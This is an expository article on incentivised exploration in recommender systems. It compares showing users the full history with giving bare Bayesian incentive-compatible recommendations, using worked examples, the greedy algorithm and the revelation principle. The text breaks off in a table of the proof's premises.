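# How much a recommender should reveal: full history or a bare recommendation in incentivised exploration

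## A platform that remembers and users who choose once

Incentivised exploration is the problem of getting a group of people to find out which option is best when each person chooses once, for their own benefit, and nobody can force the choice. Someone has to try the options that look worse, since one of them may be better, but no individual has much reason to volunteer. Economists and computer scientists study how far a recommender, such as a navigation app or a restaurant-review site, can solve this problem just by deciding what to tell people.

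Suppose two roads lead to an airport, and drivers believe the main road is faster on average. A navigation app records a road's travel time only when one of its users drives it. If every driver takes the main road, the app collects thousands of records about that road and none about the back road, so nobody finds out if the back road is ten minutes faster. A single driver could try the back road and provide that information to everyone who comes later, but would risk a slow journey and gain nothing from the discovery because the trip would already be over.

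Kremer, Mansour and Perry (2014), in *Implementing the “Wisdom of the Crowd”*, report that the president and co-founder of Waze, an app that tracks traffic through its users' phones, admitted that it sometimes sends a driver down a road because it has no information about that road. They add that Waze has to be careful how often it does this, or drivers will leave. Services that recommend films, hotels or doctors face the same difficulty. The stakes are higher in medical trials, where patients would rather have the treatment that already looks best, but the trial needs people on the other one. Mansour, Slivkins and Syrgkanis (2015) discuss this case in *Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration*.

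### The protocol

The *platform* ("principal" or "planner" in most of the literature) sees all past choices and sends the messages. A *user* ("agent") arrives once, reads a message, picks one of the available *actions* and keeps the reward. Almost everything that follows needs only two actions.

Before the first user arrives, each action has an average reward that nobody knows and that will not change. The platform announces a *messaging policy*, which is the rule that will turn whatever it has learned into a message. Then the same four steps repeat for every user:

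1. The platform applies its messaging policy to its records and sends the user a message.
2. The user reads the message and chooses an action.
3. The user receives the reward of that action.
4. The platform records the action and the reward. No other user sees them.

The platform's growing list of actions and rewards is the *history*. It doesn't show how long a driver would have taken on the other road. *Exploration and Persuasion* (Slivkins, 2021), the source of these four steps, gives this as the reason exploration is necessary. If each journey revealed the times on both roads, the platform would learn about both even if every driver took the main one.

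In this model, each user knows the initial beliefs about the two actions, the messaging policy, and their own place in the line. They know nothing about the history except what the message reveals. All users start with the same beliefs, and those beliefs are correct in that they match the distribution from which the true rewards were drawn. In the textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), Slivkins calls these two assumptions about beliefs idealised but very common in economic theory.

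Drivers don't know exactly how many others came before them, but the model assumes that users know their place in the line because this is the hard case. Mansour and colleagues point out that a policy which persuades users who know their exact position also persuades users who have only a rough idea of it. The model also makes the more restrictive assumption that the platform can commit to the policy it announced, and that users believe it has.

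The platform wants to maximise the total reward of all users. This is a generous assumption for a company funded by advertising, but Kremer and colleagues defend it for the travel site TripAdvisor by arguing that its revenue depends on the number of visitors, which is highest when the average visitor does well. The platform also does not pay users. Other researchers study payments, but Mansour and colleagues give two reasons against them. Payments change who takes part, since a paid medical trial appeals more to poorer patients. They also compensate poorly for some losses, because a discount does not make up for a bad dinner, let alone a bad medical outcome.

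### What a user believes after a message

An action's *prior mean* is its expected reward before any evidence, and its *posterior mean* is its expected reward given some evidence. How far one observation moves the posterior mean from the prior mean depends on whether rewards are certain or noisy.

With *certain* rewards, an action gives every user the same reward, so one journey down the back road is enough to move the posterior mean to the true value. With *noisy* rewards, each action has a fixed average but individual results vary around it, as journey times do from day to day. Suppose a restaurant gives either a good meal or a bad one, and diners at first consider every success rate between 0 and 1 equally likely. The prior mean is 0.5. After three meals, one of them good, the posterior mean is 2/5 (one good meal plus one, over three meals plus two). A fourth diner now has a somewhat lower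 opinion of the restaurant but is still far from certain of its success rate.

A user picks the action with the highest posterior mean given the message. To calculate it, the user must also make an assumption about how earlier users chose, because their choices determined what the platform could learn. The assumption in the model is that they all followed this same rule.

Messages usually contain less than the platform knows, so a user has to work out what to believe after a message that could have followed several different histories. The answer is an average. Suppose that the platform's records can come out in three ways, and that they bear on how many minutes the back road saves:

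| History | Probability | Posterior mean for the back road | Message |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 9 | "back road" |
| B | 0.3 | 4 | "back road" |
| C | 0.5 | 2 | "main road" |

A driver who reads "back road" cannot tell A from B. But the driver knows the policy, and so knows that the message follows A two times in five and B three times in five. The posterior mean under the message is 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 4 = 6. This is the *law of iterated expectations*: averaging the posterior means over whatever a coarser message hides gives the posterior mean under that message. In symbols, with X for the reward,

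E[ E[X | history] | message ] = E[X | message].

Slivkins allows the message to depend on the history and on a random draw, such as a coin toss, provided the draw is independent of the rewards.

The law implies that no messaging policy can make users more optimistic on average. The driver's estimate is 6 half the time and 2 half the time, which averages to 4, the same as the prior mean (0.2 × 9 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.5 × 2). The platform can only affect when users are optimistic, by choosing which histories share a message.

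The example also shows why users have to know the policy, since the weights of two fifths and three fifths come from it. If the platform secretly sent "back road" after all three histories, the message would carry no information, and a driver whose estimate was still 6 minutes would be off by 2 minutes.

### A running example

Kremer and colleagues illustrate their theory with a pair of actions that will serve here too. Rewards are certain. Action 1 pays a fixed unknown amount R1, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between -1 and 5. Action 2 pays a fixed unknown amount R2, equally likely to lie anywhere between -5 and 5. The two are independent. The prior means are therefore 2 and 0, and a user with no other information takes action 1. (It may help to think of minutes saved compared with some third, familiar road.)

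Once the first user has taken action 1, the platform knows R1 exactly. Suppose it tells the second user only that R1 is at most 1. The second user then knows that R1 lies between -1 and 1, with every value in that range equally likely. By the law of iterated expectations, the second user's posterior mean for action 1 is the average of those values, which is 0. The prior mean was 2, so action 1 now has the same mean as the prior mean of action 2.

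What a platform can achieve lies between two benchmarks. In the lower one, the platform tells users nothing, so they all take action 1 and earn an average of 2.00. They take action 1 even when R1 is -1, because each user learns this only after choosing and cannot warn the next.

In the upper benchmark, every user gets the better action. For a given value r of R1, action 2 is better with probability (5 - r)/10, and when it is, its reward is higher by (5 - r)/2 on average. The expected improvement is the product, (5 - r)²/20. Averaged over all values of r from -1 to 5, this is 0.60, so users average 2.60. Overall, action 2 is better in 30% of cases, by an average of 2.

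The potential gain is therefore 0.60 per user. No platform can achieve all of it, because somebody has to try action 2 before anyone knows its reward.

### Exploration, exploitation and regret

*Exploitation* means choosing the action that looks best on present evidence. *Exploration* means choosing an action in order to learn about it. In the running example, a second user who takes action 2 without having heard anything gives up 2 on average (a prior mean of 0 instead of 2). Every later user then gains 0.60 on average, because the platform knows both payoffs and can recommend the action with the larger one. After four later users, the total expected gain exceeds the second user's loss. With thousands of users it is far larger, but the second user is still worse off on average for exploring. Ramalingam, Bastani and Roth (2026), in *Prior-Agnostic Incentive-Compatible Exploration*, add that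 this conflict of interest can make the platform's learning fail completely, since all its data come from the choices of the people it advises.

If users did as they were told, the conflict would vanish and a *multi-armed bandit* problem would remain, in which a single decision-maker balances exploration against exploitation over many rounds. The name comes from a gambler facing a row of slot machines, or one-armed bandits, which is why this literature calls actions "arms". The standard measure of performance there is *regret*, the total reward lost compared with always choosing the better action. For T users whose two actions have average rewards μ1 and μ2,

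regret = T × max(μ1, μ2) - expected total reward.

One can calculate regret for a particular pair of rewards or average it over the prior, which gives *Bayesian regret*. How regret grows with T matters most. In the running example, Bayesian regret under silence is 0.60 × T. This is *linear* regret, so the average loss per user stays at 0.60 however many users arrive.

By comparison, a platform that could give orders would send the first user to action 1, at an expected loss of 0.60 against the upper benchmark, and the second to action 2, at an expected loss of 2.60. It would make no mistakes from the third user on, so its total regret would be 3.20 whether there were a hundred users or a million.

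Noise slows learning because a few bad results may be bad luck. Slivkins describes a simple method that picks between the two actions at random until the data show with high confidence which is better, then keeps using that one. Ignoring a logarithmic factor, its regret grows no faster than the square root of T, so the average loss per user still shrinks towards zero. No method can improve on that growth rate in the worst case. A platform that cannot give users orders has to approach these benchmarks.

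### Where the question came from

Two groups of economists and computer scientists arrived at the problem at about the same time. Kremer, Mansour and Perry presented a preliminary version of their paper at a conference in 2013 and published it in 2014. They worked out the best possible policy for two actions with deterministic rewards. The other founding paper, *Recommender Systems as Mechanisms for Social Learning* (Che and Hörner, 2017), appeared in a 2018 issue of the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*. An earlier working-paper version, *Optimal Design for Social Learning* (Che and Hörner, 2015), dates the first draft to November 2012.

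In Che and Hörner's model, a new product, such as a film, is either good or bad, and users arrive in a continuous stream. Given their prior beliefs, users expect the film to be worth less than what they give up to watch it, so without guidance nobody watches. The more people watch, the sooner the platform receives proof that a good film is good. Che and Hörner call a recommendation that the platform makes before it has this proof "spam", and they ask how much spam users will tolerate.

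Mansour and colleagues brought the question into machine learning in a 2015 conference paper, published in a journal in 2020. They allowed noisy rewards and more than two actions, and they measured success by regret, as bandit researchers do. The protocol is still the common starting point. In *On Incentivized Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information*, Chakarov, Cohen and Srebro (2026) start from the version with deterministic rewards and then let users hear things that the platform does not know about, such as a traffic report on the radio.

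The protocol allows any message, such as a table of statistics, a star rating or a selection of reviews. Slivkins considers two extremes. Under *full revelation* the platform shows every user the entire history. Under a *bare recommendation* it names one action and gives no supporting information. This still differs greatly from silence, because the platform consults the whole history before choosing the action. Slivkins concludes that full revelation "does not work" and a bare recommendation "suffices", although one might expect more information to serve users better and distrust a site that hides its records.

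## Showing every user the full history

Under full revelation, every user sees all the evidence and can make the best choice it allows. This is not necessarily best for the group, because the evidence published today determines which evidence users produce tomorrow. Kremer and colleagues call it naive to assume otherwise.

When a user sees the whole history, an action's posterior mean given the message is its posterior mean given the history. Each user therefore picks the action with the highest posterior mean given the results so far. This is the *greedy algorithm*, which never explores on purpose. A platform that publishes its full records gets greedy learning, even if its engineers know a much better bandit algorithm. Publishing only each restaurant's average rating and number of reviews has the same effect when meals are either good or bad, because those two numbers are enough to calculate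 the posterior mean.

### The running example under full revelation

In the running example, the first user takes action 1 and the platform publishes R1. The second user compares R1 with 0, the prior mean of action 2, and switches to action 2 only if R1 is 0 or less. Since R1 is equally likely to lie anywhere between -1 and 5, this happens with probability 1/6. Otherwise the second user takes action 1 again, which reveals nothing new, so every later user has the same evidence and makes the same choice.

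If the second user does switch, both rewards become public and all later users take the larger one. For a given value r of R1, this is worth (5 - r)²/20 more on average than always taking action 1, but users now get this gain only when r lies between -1 and 0. The average gain is

(1/6) × ∫ (5 - r)²/20 dr, from r = -1 to r = 0, which equals 91/360, or about 0.25.

Under full revelation, users from the third onwards earn about 2.25 on average, compared with 2.00 under silence and 2.60 if they always got the better action. Full revelation therefore captures only 42% of the potential gain over silence. In about seven out of ten cases in which action 2 is better, users never find out that it is.

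No user has made a mistake. If R1 is 1, for example, the second user prefers a certain reward of 1 to action 2, which is worth 0 on average, even though trying action 2 would bring every later user an expected gain of 0.8.

Kremer and colleagues mention a real case that looks similar, in which an Israeli court ordered the government to publish the results of child liver transplants in public hospitals. The evidence was far from statistically significant, but parents overwhelmingly took their children abroad for the operation, and transplants in Israel virtually stopped. With so few new operations, there was little chance to learn whether the hospitals' record was partly bad luck.

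### Why users may never try the other action

A theorem limits how much noisy rewards can help exploration. Noise might help because a run of bad luck with action 1 can drive users to action 2 even when action 1 is good. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) credits the theorem's proof to Mark Sellke, then at Stanford University.

Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and action 1 has a higher prior mean than action 2 (m1 > m2). If every user sees the full history, the probability that nobody ever tries action 2 is at least m1 - m2.

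The theorem holds for any number of users, any kind of noise and any prior, including priors under which one action's rewards carry information about the other's. The proof tracks action 1's *lead* Z, the expected value of μ1 - μ2 given the history so far. Z starts at m1 - m2, and users keep choosing action 1 as long as Z is positive.

1. New evidence can move Z up or down, but by the law of iterated expectations the average change is zero. If users could already tell that tomorrow's evidence would lower Z on average, they should have lowered it today. A quantity with this property is a *martingale*. A gambler's wealth in a series of fair bets is another example.
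2. Now freeze Z at the moment when some user is about to try action 2, or after the last user if nobody does. The average frozen value is still m1 - m2. Before the freeze each step changes Z by zero on average, and after it each step changes Z by exactly zero. This is the *optional stopping theorem*. In gambling terms, a player who makes fair bets and has to go home by midnight cannot come out ahead on average by choosing when to leave.
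3. Let p be the probability that nobody tries action 2. If somebody does, the frozen value is at most 0, since that user would otherwise have stayed with action 1. If nobody does, the frozen value is at most 1, because rewards lie between 0 and 1. Therefore

m1 - m2 = average frozen value ≤ (1 - p) × 0 + p × 1 = p.

Action 1's lead cannot disappear on average. If it falls to zero in some possible futures, it must remain positive in others, and in those futures users always choose action 1.

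The true probability can be much higher than the theorem guarantees. Adding 5 to every reward and dividing by 10 brings the running example into the range from 0 to 1. The prior means become 0.7 and 0.5, so the guarantee is 0.2, but the true probability is 5/6. The guarantee is low because the third step allows for a lead as large as 1 when nobody tries action 2, while the lead in the example averages only 0.25 in that case.

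The restaurant example from the previous section has noisy rewards, and its probabilities can be calculated exactly. Suppose diners consider every success rate equally likely for two restaurants, and the only review so far is of one good meal at the first. The posterior means are 2/3 and 1/2, so the theorem guarantees a probability of at least 1/6 that diners never try the second restaurant. They keep going to the first until it has served as many bad meals as good ones, and then try the second if they break ties in its favour. If the first restaurant's true success rate s is above 1/2, its good meals always outnumber its bad ones with probability (2s - 1)/s. If s is 1/2 or less, the two counts are certain to become equal eventually. Averaged over what diners believe about s after one good meal, the probability that they never try the second restaurant is exactly 1/2.

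Changing the message cannot prevent every failure of this kind. Sellke and Slivkins (2020) point out in *The Price of Incentivizing Exploration* that if action 1 is certain to be worth more than the prior mean of action 2, no messaging policy can get anyone to try action 2. In the running example, R1 can fall below 0, so a different message could do better than showing the full history.

### When the loss grows with every user

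Leaving an action untried does no harm if the action is worse, so showing that full revelation does lasting damage also requires a reasonable chance that the untried action is better. Slivkins proves that Bayesian regret is linear if the two actions' average rewards are independent under the prior and each has a positive probability density everywhere between 0 and 1.

The proof picks a small number α such that μ1 exceeds 1 - 2α with probability at most (m1 - m2)/2. By Sellke's theorem, there is then a probability of at least (m1 - m2)/2 that nobody tries action 2 and μ1 is below 1 - 2α. Let q be the probability that μ2 is above 1 - α. As long as nobody has tried action 2, the history contains only rewards from action 1, which carry no information about μ2. So the two probabilities multiply. When both events occur, every user loses at least α, and therefore

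Bayesian regret ≥ T × α × q × (m1 - m2)/2.

This inequality also holds for the rescaled running example, with α = 0.03 and q = 0.03. It guarantees a loss of at least 0.00009 per user, or 0.0009 in the original units. The true loss in those units is about 0.35, almost four hundred times as much. The result proves that the average loss never vanishes, but it is a poor guide to how large the loss is.

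Banihashem and colleagues extend the result to correlated priors, provided that action 2 has some chance of being excellent whatever the value of action 1. They also replace Bayesian users with users who judge each action roughly by its average rating, starting from N reviews of each. An older argument for failure relied on all N reviews of the better action being bad, which is extremely unlikely when N is large. Banihashem and colleagues show that if the actions' true success rates differ by less than about 1/√N, the probability that everyone picks the worse action is at least of order 1/√N. With a hundred times as many initial reviews, this lower bound would fall only tenfold.

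The results also depend on how optimistic users are. Pessimistic users, who rate an action near the bottom of the range that the evidence allows, fail about as often as neutral ones. Optimistic users rate it near the top. This favours actions with few reviews, because their range is wide, so optimists explore without meaning to. The probability of failure falls exponentially as optimism increases, and a small share of optimists brings most of the benefit. But for any fixed degree of optimism, regret remains linear.

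Users who choose several times have a selfish reason to explore, since they can use what they learn. Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026), in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, study users who each make a short run of choices after reading the full history. In the easiest case, where rewards are certain and each user makes two choices and cares only about the better result, the first user tries both actions, which solves the problem. But when results are either good or bad and each try carries a small penalty, they prove that Bayesian regret is still linear for runs of any fixed length, whether users care about the sum of their results, the best one or the worst one. Users stop exploring when it no longer benefits them, which is too early for everyone else.

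### How this differs from an information cascade

Economists have a better-known explanation for crowds that settle on the wrong option, the *information cascade*, which Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch introduced in 1992. Each person has some private information, such as a friend's tip about a restaurant, and can see which restaurant others chose but not what tips they had. After a few people have gone to the same place, the next person does best to follow them and ignore their own tip. From then on, choices reveal nothing about tips, so the crowd can remain wrong even if most people's tips favour the other restaurant.

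In a cascade, people have the information but don't share it. If everyone published their private signals, the problem would go away. Banihashem and colleagues write in their 2023 paper that a planner who knew all these signals would only need to exploit.

Under full revelation, everything anyone knows is already public. Users still don't know the result of an action that nobody has taken, and publishing more information cannot reveal it.

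### When greedy choices are enough

The greedy algorithm learns in some settings, including some plausible ones. In each, the missing information comes from something other than deliberate exploration.

The basic model assumes that an action is equally good for everyone. Suppose instead that the main road suits drivers from the south of the city and the back road suits those from the north. Each group then takes the road that suits it, and the platform gets data on both.

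Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, turn this idea into a theorem about two actions, such as two medical treatments. Each patient arrives with a list of known characteristics, the *context*, which one can write as a vector X. The expected reward of a treatment is a weighted sum of these characteristics, with unknown weights. Their main assumption is *covariate diversity*. For every vector u, the patients for whom Xᵀu ≥ 0 must still vary in every direction, which means that the smallest eigenvalue of

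E[ X Xᵀ × 1(Xᵀu ≥ 0) ]

must be at least some fixed positive number. It follows that, whatever the current estimates, each treatment looks best for at least a fixed share of patients, and these patients differ enough from one another to reveal all the weights. Under this and some standard assumptions, greedy regret grows only like log T, which is the best possible rate.

Covariate diversity is a stronger condition than its name suggests. It fails if any characteristic is the same for everyone, as with the constant term that linear models often include to represent how good a treatment is overall. In effect, the condition rules out one treatment being better for all patients, which is the case that matters most in the two-roads example. Bastani and colleagues show that without the condition, greedy choices sometimes still lead to the right policy but can also fail and produce linear regret.

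Later work has strengthened the case for greedy choice. Bastani and colleagues report that Kannan and co-authors (2018) let an adversary choose the contexts, then added random noise to them, and found that even a little noise was enough for greedy to learn at the optimal rate. *Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (2020) contains a stronger result: under diversity conditions of this kind, greedy almost matches the best Bayesian regret rate any algorithm can achieve on the same problem. Bastani and colleagues also cite a test by Bietti and co-authors (2018) on 524 public datasets, in which greedy had lower regret than a wide range of bandit algorithms on more than 400.

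These results assume that earlier users' characteristics are recorded, but people who write reviews seldom describe themselves in such detail. Acemoglu and co-authors (2022) studied review systems in which later users cannot see the personal information behind earlier choices. Differences between users take the place of exploration here too. Banihashem and colleagues (2023) report that that study reached similar positive conclusions under different but also very strong assumptions.

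**Very many actions.** *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms* (Bayati, Hamidi and colleagues, 2020) studies problems with at least √T actions, such as a thousand restaurants for a million diners. It assumes that the share of actions within a distance ε of the maximum is roughly proportional to ε, so plenty are close to the best possible. Greedy drops any restaurant that has a bad enough run, including many good ones. But with so many near the top, at least one of them very likely never has such a run, and diners settle there. With √T actions and good-or-bad rewards, greedy regret grows no faster than √T, ignoring logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can do better. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Jedor, Louëdec and Perchet, 2021) proves similar near-optimal guarantees for a greedy algorithm that first narrows a large set of actions to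 a random sample.

The greedy algorithm of Bayati and colleagues begins by trying every action once, which self-interested users would not do on a platform that cannot give them orders. Suppose diners consider all success rates equally likely for every restaurant. They will stay with each restaurant until its bad meals outnumber its good ones, then try a new one. A short calculation shows that they try about three restaurants on average before settling on one permanently, and that its average success rate is about 0.81. The best of a thousand restaurants would have a rate close to 1. The algorithm's good performance therefore depends on an initial round of exploration that someone other than the users has to arrange.

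Sellke's theorem becomes weaker as the number of actions grows. His argument still works if it compares one favourite with a group of rivals. The probability that nobody ever tries any of the rivals is at least the favourite's prior mean minus the expected value of the best rival. With many promising rivals this difference is negative, so the theorem no longer guarantees failure. Banihashem and colleagues state a broader version that also allows a group of favourites, but it is false as written. In one counterexample, the only rival is a sure reward of 0.6 and the favourites are two independent gambles, each equally likely to pay every user 1 or every user 0. The better of the two gambles is worth 0.75 on average, so their formula gives a probability of at least 0.15 that nobody takes the sure reward. But the first user takes it, because each gamble on its own is worth 0.5 on average.

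Sometimes one action's reward reveals another's. Suppose drivers know that the travel times on two roads always add up to 60 minutes. If the history shows that the main road takes 35 minutes, they know the back road takes 25, and nobody has to explore it. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) establishes exactly when known links between rewards are strong enough for the greedy algorithm to succeed.

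Their condition is *self-identifiability*, which means that for every inferior action, knowing its true average reward is enough to prove that it is inferior. If the condition fails, there is a *decoy*, a false account of the rewards in which some inferior action is the best one and has the same average reward as it does in reality. Users who believe the decoy take that action, get the reward they expected, and never find a reason to change their minds. The running example has many decoys because, whatever R1 is, action 2 could still have a lower reward.

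For problems with finitely many possible reward functions, greedy regret grows only logarithmically if the problem is self-identifiable. Otherwise, greedy has a positive probability of getting stuck on a decoy for ever, which makes expected regret linear. Both results are proved for a version of greedy that starts with at least one observation and chooses the reward function that best fits the data, instead of calculating posterior means. In the failure result, greedy starts with one observation of every action, so trying each option once is not enough to keep it from getting stuck. But the probability of getting stuck may be very small, in which case the linear loss would matter only with an enormous number of users.

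Self-identifiability is rare when all users are alike. Slivkins and colleagues find decoys for almost all instances of several standard problems, including those in which rewards are linear or polynomial functions of an action's features. They also find decoys when users know only that similar actions have similar rewards. When users differ, whether greedy succeeds depends on how much one user's experience applies to others. With linear rewards and sufficiently varied contexts, results from one kind of user determine the rewards for every other kind, and greedy succeeds. If users know only that similar people get similar rewards, greedy fails in almost all instances, however varied the users are.

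## Why a recommendation can replace any longer message

Showing the full history is only one possible messaging policy. A platform could also publish average ratings, pick out a few reviews, or warn that the main road is slower than usual, and it could change the format from one user to the next. There are too many formats to check one by one, but a short argument shows that whatever a platform can get users to do with messages of any kind, it can also get them to do by recommending one action without giving reasons.

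### When it pays to follow a recommendation

A *recommendation policy* is a messaging policy whose only messages are the names of actions. It is *Bayesian incentive-compatible* (BIC) if following the recommendation maximises each user's expected reward, given that earlier users followed theirs. In symbols, for every user, every action a that the policy might recommend to that user, and every other action b,

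E[ μa - μb | the user reads "choose a", and all earlier users followed their recommendations ] ≥ 0,

where μa and μb are the average rewards of the two actions.

The expectation is an average over all the histories that would lead the platform to send this recommendation. The platform may therefore know, on a particular occasion, that action a looks worse, and the policy can still be BIC. It also follows that BIC is a property of a whole policy and not of a single piece of advice. In the running example, R1 is equally likely to lie anywhere between -1 and 5, and action 2 is worth 0 on average. Suppose that the second user reads "choose 2":

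- If the platform sends this message whenever R1 is below 0, the average R1 behind it is -0.5, so the user gains 0.5 by obeying.
- If it sends the message whenever R1 is below 1, the average is 0 and the user is indifferent.
- If it sends the message whenever R1 is below 2, the average is 0.5, so the user would lose 0.5 by obeying and takes action 1 instead.

The words are the same each time, and only the user's knowledge of the policy makes the difference.

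The condition that earlier users obeyed is not circular, because the first user has no predecessors. One can check the inequality for the first user, then for the second given that the first obeyed, and so on.

Both Kremer and colleagues and Slivkins prove that, with two actions, it is enough to check that the user will follow the recommendation "choose 2". Before reading anything, the user expects action 1 to be at least as good as action 2. This initial expectation is an average of what the user will expect after each of the two recommendations. If "choose 2" makes action 2 look at least as good, "choose 1" has to make action 1 look at least as good, or the average would favour action 2. In the example where the cut-off is 1, a user who reads "choose 1" knows that R1 lies between 1 and 5, which makes it 3 on average.

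### Turning messages into actions

Take any messaging policy, however elaborate. The platform can build a recommendation policy from it in three steps:

1. It works out, in private, which message the original policy would send.
2. It works out which action the user would take after reading that message.
3. It sends the user the name of that action and nothing else.

Users will follow these recommendations. To see why, suppose that under the original policy the messages m1, m2, ..., mk would all lead a certain user to choose action a. After each of them, the user would have expected a to be at least as good as any other action b. A user who reads only "choose a" cannot tell which of the k messages the platform has replaced, but knows the policy and can calculate the probability of each. Call these probabilities w1, w2, ..., wk. By the law of iterated expectations,

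E[ μa - μb | "choose a" ] = w1 × E[ μa - μb | m1 ] + ... + wk × E[ μa - μb | mk ].

No term on the right is negative, so the left side isn't negative either, and the user does best to obey.

The first user does what they would have done under the original policy, so the platform has the same records after that user. Given those records, the original policy would have produced the same message for the second user, so the second user also takes the same action. The same reasoning applies to each later user. Because every user takes the same action in the same circumstances under both policies, the platform learns the same things, and total reward and regret do not change.

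Economists call this a *revelation principle*. Kremer and colleagues state it for their model without proof, as a special case of a theorem Roger Myerson published in 1986. The proof above is essentially the one Slivkins gives.

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) use the same step in *Bayesian Persuasion*, the standard economic model of one person who influences another's choice by deciding what information to provide. They call a signal *straightforward* if its messages are recommended actions and the receiver always follows them, and they prove that a sender can achieve with straightforward signals anything that any signal can achieve. Their proof replaces all the messages that lead to action a with the single message a. Since a was a best response to each of the old messages, it is a best response to the new one. Kamenica and Gentzkow add that this is only an analogy to the classic revelation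 principle. That principle takes what people know as given, while here the sender decides what the receiver will know.

*Information Design* (Bergemann and Morris, 2019) extends the framework to many players whose choices affect one another. It argues that every message leads to some action, so "we might as well label messages by the actions to which they give rise." Bergemann and Morris use the term *obedience* for the requirement that players want to follow the recommendations they receive. BIC is the same requirement for users who arrive one after another.

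Given this result, the platform only has to choose which action to recommend to each user, based on past actions and rewards. A policy that does this is a bandit algorithm, so Mansour and colleagues treat the platform's task as designing a bandit algorithm that also satisfies the BIC inequalities. The design doesn't need to cover wording, star ratings or which reviews to display.

### Merging good news with bad

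The argument so far shows only that a recommendation can do as well as a longer message. A small example shows that it can do more than full disclosure. The *posterior gap* is the expected advantage of action 2 over action 1, given what the platform knows.

Suppose the platform's records could imply a posterior gap of +0.3 or +0.1. A user who saw the records would choose action 2 in both cases. If the platform instead sends only "choose 2" in either case, the user expects to gain between 0.1 and 0.3, or 0.2 if the two cases are equally likely. The user does not learn which gap the records imply, but knowing it would not change the choice.

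Now suppose the gap is equally likely to be +0.3 or -0.2. A user who saw the records would refuse action 2 when the gap was -0.2. A user who reads only "choose 2" expects an average gap of 0.5 × 0.3 - 0.5 × 0.2 = +0.05 and follows the recommendation, so the platform gets action 2 whether the gap is +0.3 or -0.2.

To get action 2 in both cases with full disclosure, the platform would need both 0.3 ≥ 0 and -0.2 ≥ 0, and the second is false. With a recommendation it needs only 0.05 ≥ 0. Disclosure adds constraints because users must be willing to act on each separate message, while a recommendation policy has one message per action. The number of added constraints can grow quickly with the number of past users. If nine diners have each gone to one of two restaurants and had a good or a bad meal, there are up to 4⁹ = 262,144 possible histories. A platform that shows the tenth diner the history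 has to satisfy an inequality for every history after which it wants that diner to choose the second restaurant, whereas a platform that recommends the second restaurant after those same histories has to satisfy only one inequality in total.

Adding a third possible record completes the example, since users must start out preferring action 1:

| Posterior gap | Probability | Choice if the user sees the records | Bare recommendation |
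|---|---|---|---|
| +0.3 | 0.2 | action 2 | "choose 2" |
| -0.2 | 0.2 | action 1 | "choose 2" |
| -0.5 | 0.6 | action 1 | "choose 1" |

Under full disclosure the user tries action 2 in 20% of cases, and under the recommendation policy in 40%.

Users won't follow every recommendation. If the platform said "choose 2" after all three records, the average gap would be 0.06 - 0.04 - 0.30 = -0.28, and the user would ignore it. The user might also ignore it if the platform said "choose 2" after only the first two records. For example, if the gap of -0.2 were twice as likely as the gap of +0.3, the average gap would be about -0.03. The revelation argument guarantees obedience only to recommendations that the platform derives from what users would have done anyway. For any other recommendation, the platform has to check the BIC inequality.

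### What the user gives up

A policy that suits the platform's aim may not be best for the user. Compared with always taking action 1, the user in the table gains 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 on average from seeing the records. The recommendations bring a gain of only 0.06 - 0.04 = 0.02, because the user also takes action 2 when the gap is -0.2. The user's loss of 0.04 lets the platform learn about action 2.

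The user still does slightly better than with no message, and no BIC policy can leave a user worse off on average than no message would. After each possible recommendation, obeying is at least as good as taking action 1, so it is also at least as good on average. Kamenica and Gentzkow conclude from their version of this fact that if real-world persuasion systematically harms the people it targets, that suggests those people are not fully rational.

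The comparison between 0.06 and 0.02 also treats the platform's records as fixed, but they depend on what earlier users did. A late user might prefer a bare recommendation based on records of both actions to a full history that covers only action 1. In the running example, users from the third onwards get about 2.25 on average under full revelation, but could get 2.60 from a bare recommendation if the platform had records of both rewards. So a user would like to see the full history while everyone else gets only recommendations.

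### Recommending whatever looks best

In one special case, the revelation argument doesn't require calculating what users would do. Suppose the platform bases its recommendation on a *signal*, meaning some body of evidence such as the full history, last month's reviews or a random sample of journeys. If it always recommends the action with the highest posterior mean given that signal, the policy is BIC, and the platform never has to disclose the signal.

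The proof uses the same averaging step. For each value the signal could take, the recommended action has a posterior mean at least as high as any other action's. A user who reads "choose a" averages over the signal values that lead to this recommendation, which preserves the inequality.

The special case also shows that a BIC policy always exists. *Bayesian Exploration* (2016) reaches the same conclusion for a harder problem, in which several users choose in each round and may affect one another's rewards. That result follows from a link to *Bayes correlated equilibrium*, an economic concept that describes all the outcomes an information designer can bring about. BIC recommendations are the case of this equilibrium in which users have no private information.

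However, this policy does not solve the exploration problem. If the signal is the full history, the policy is the greedy algorithm, so a platform that hides its records and recommends the action that currently looks best explores just as little as one that publishes everything. Hiding the history helps only if the platform gives the same recommendation after histories that would have led informed users to different actions.

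Even so, the greedy recommendation is a useful starting point, because users often do strictly better by obeying it. In the running example, the third user sees "choose 2" only if R1 was below 0, which led the second user to try action 2, and action 2 turned out better. Obeying then gains the third user about 2.76 on average, far more than the user needs to follow the advice.

The platform can use part of this gain to pay for exploration. It could also send "choose 2" to the third user in some cases where nobody has tried action 2. The user would not know which kind of case it was, and would obey as long as the good cases outweighed the bad ones. Multiplying the BIC inequality by the probability of the message makes it easier to see how much room there is. Kremer and colleagues write it in this form, as a gain from exploitation minus a loss from exploration:

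(probability that the platform knows action 2 is better) × (average gain in those cases) ≥ (probability that it is exploring) × (average loss in those cases).

Under the greedy policy, the left side is about 0.25 for the third user. If the platform also sends "choose 2" whenever R1 is between 0 and some cut-off y, the right side is y²/12, so the inequality holds for any y up to 1.74. Setting y to 1.74 raises the chance that somebody tries action 2 from 17% to 46%. Nobody is paid or forced, and every user still does best to follow the recommendation. The platform can do better still by also changing the second user's recommendation.

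### The premises behind the proof

The averaging argument is only a few lines long, but it relies on seven assumptions about users and the platform.

| Premise | Where the argument uses it |
|---|---|
| Users know the policy. | They need it to work out which histories could lie behind "choose 2". |
| The platform keeps to the policy (commitment). | Otherwise the probabilities that users calculate from the announced policy are wrong. |
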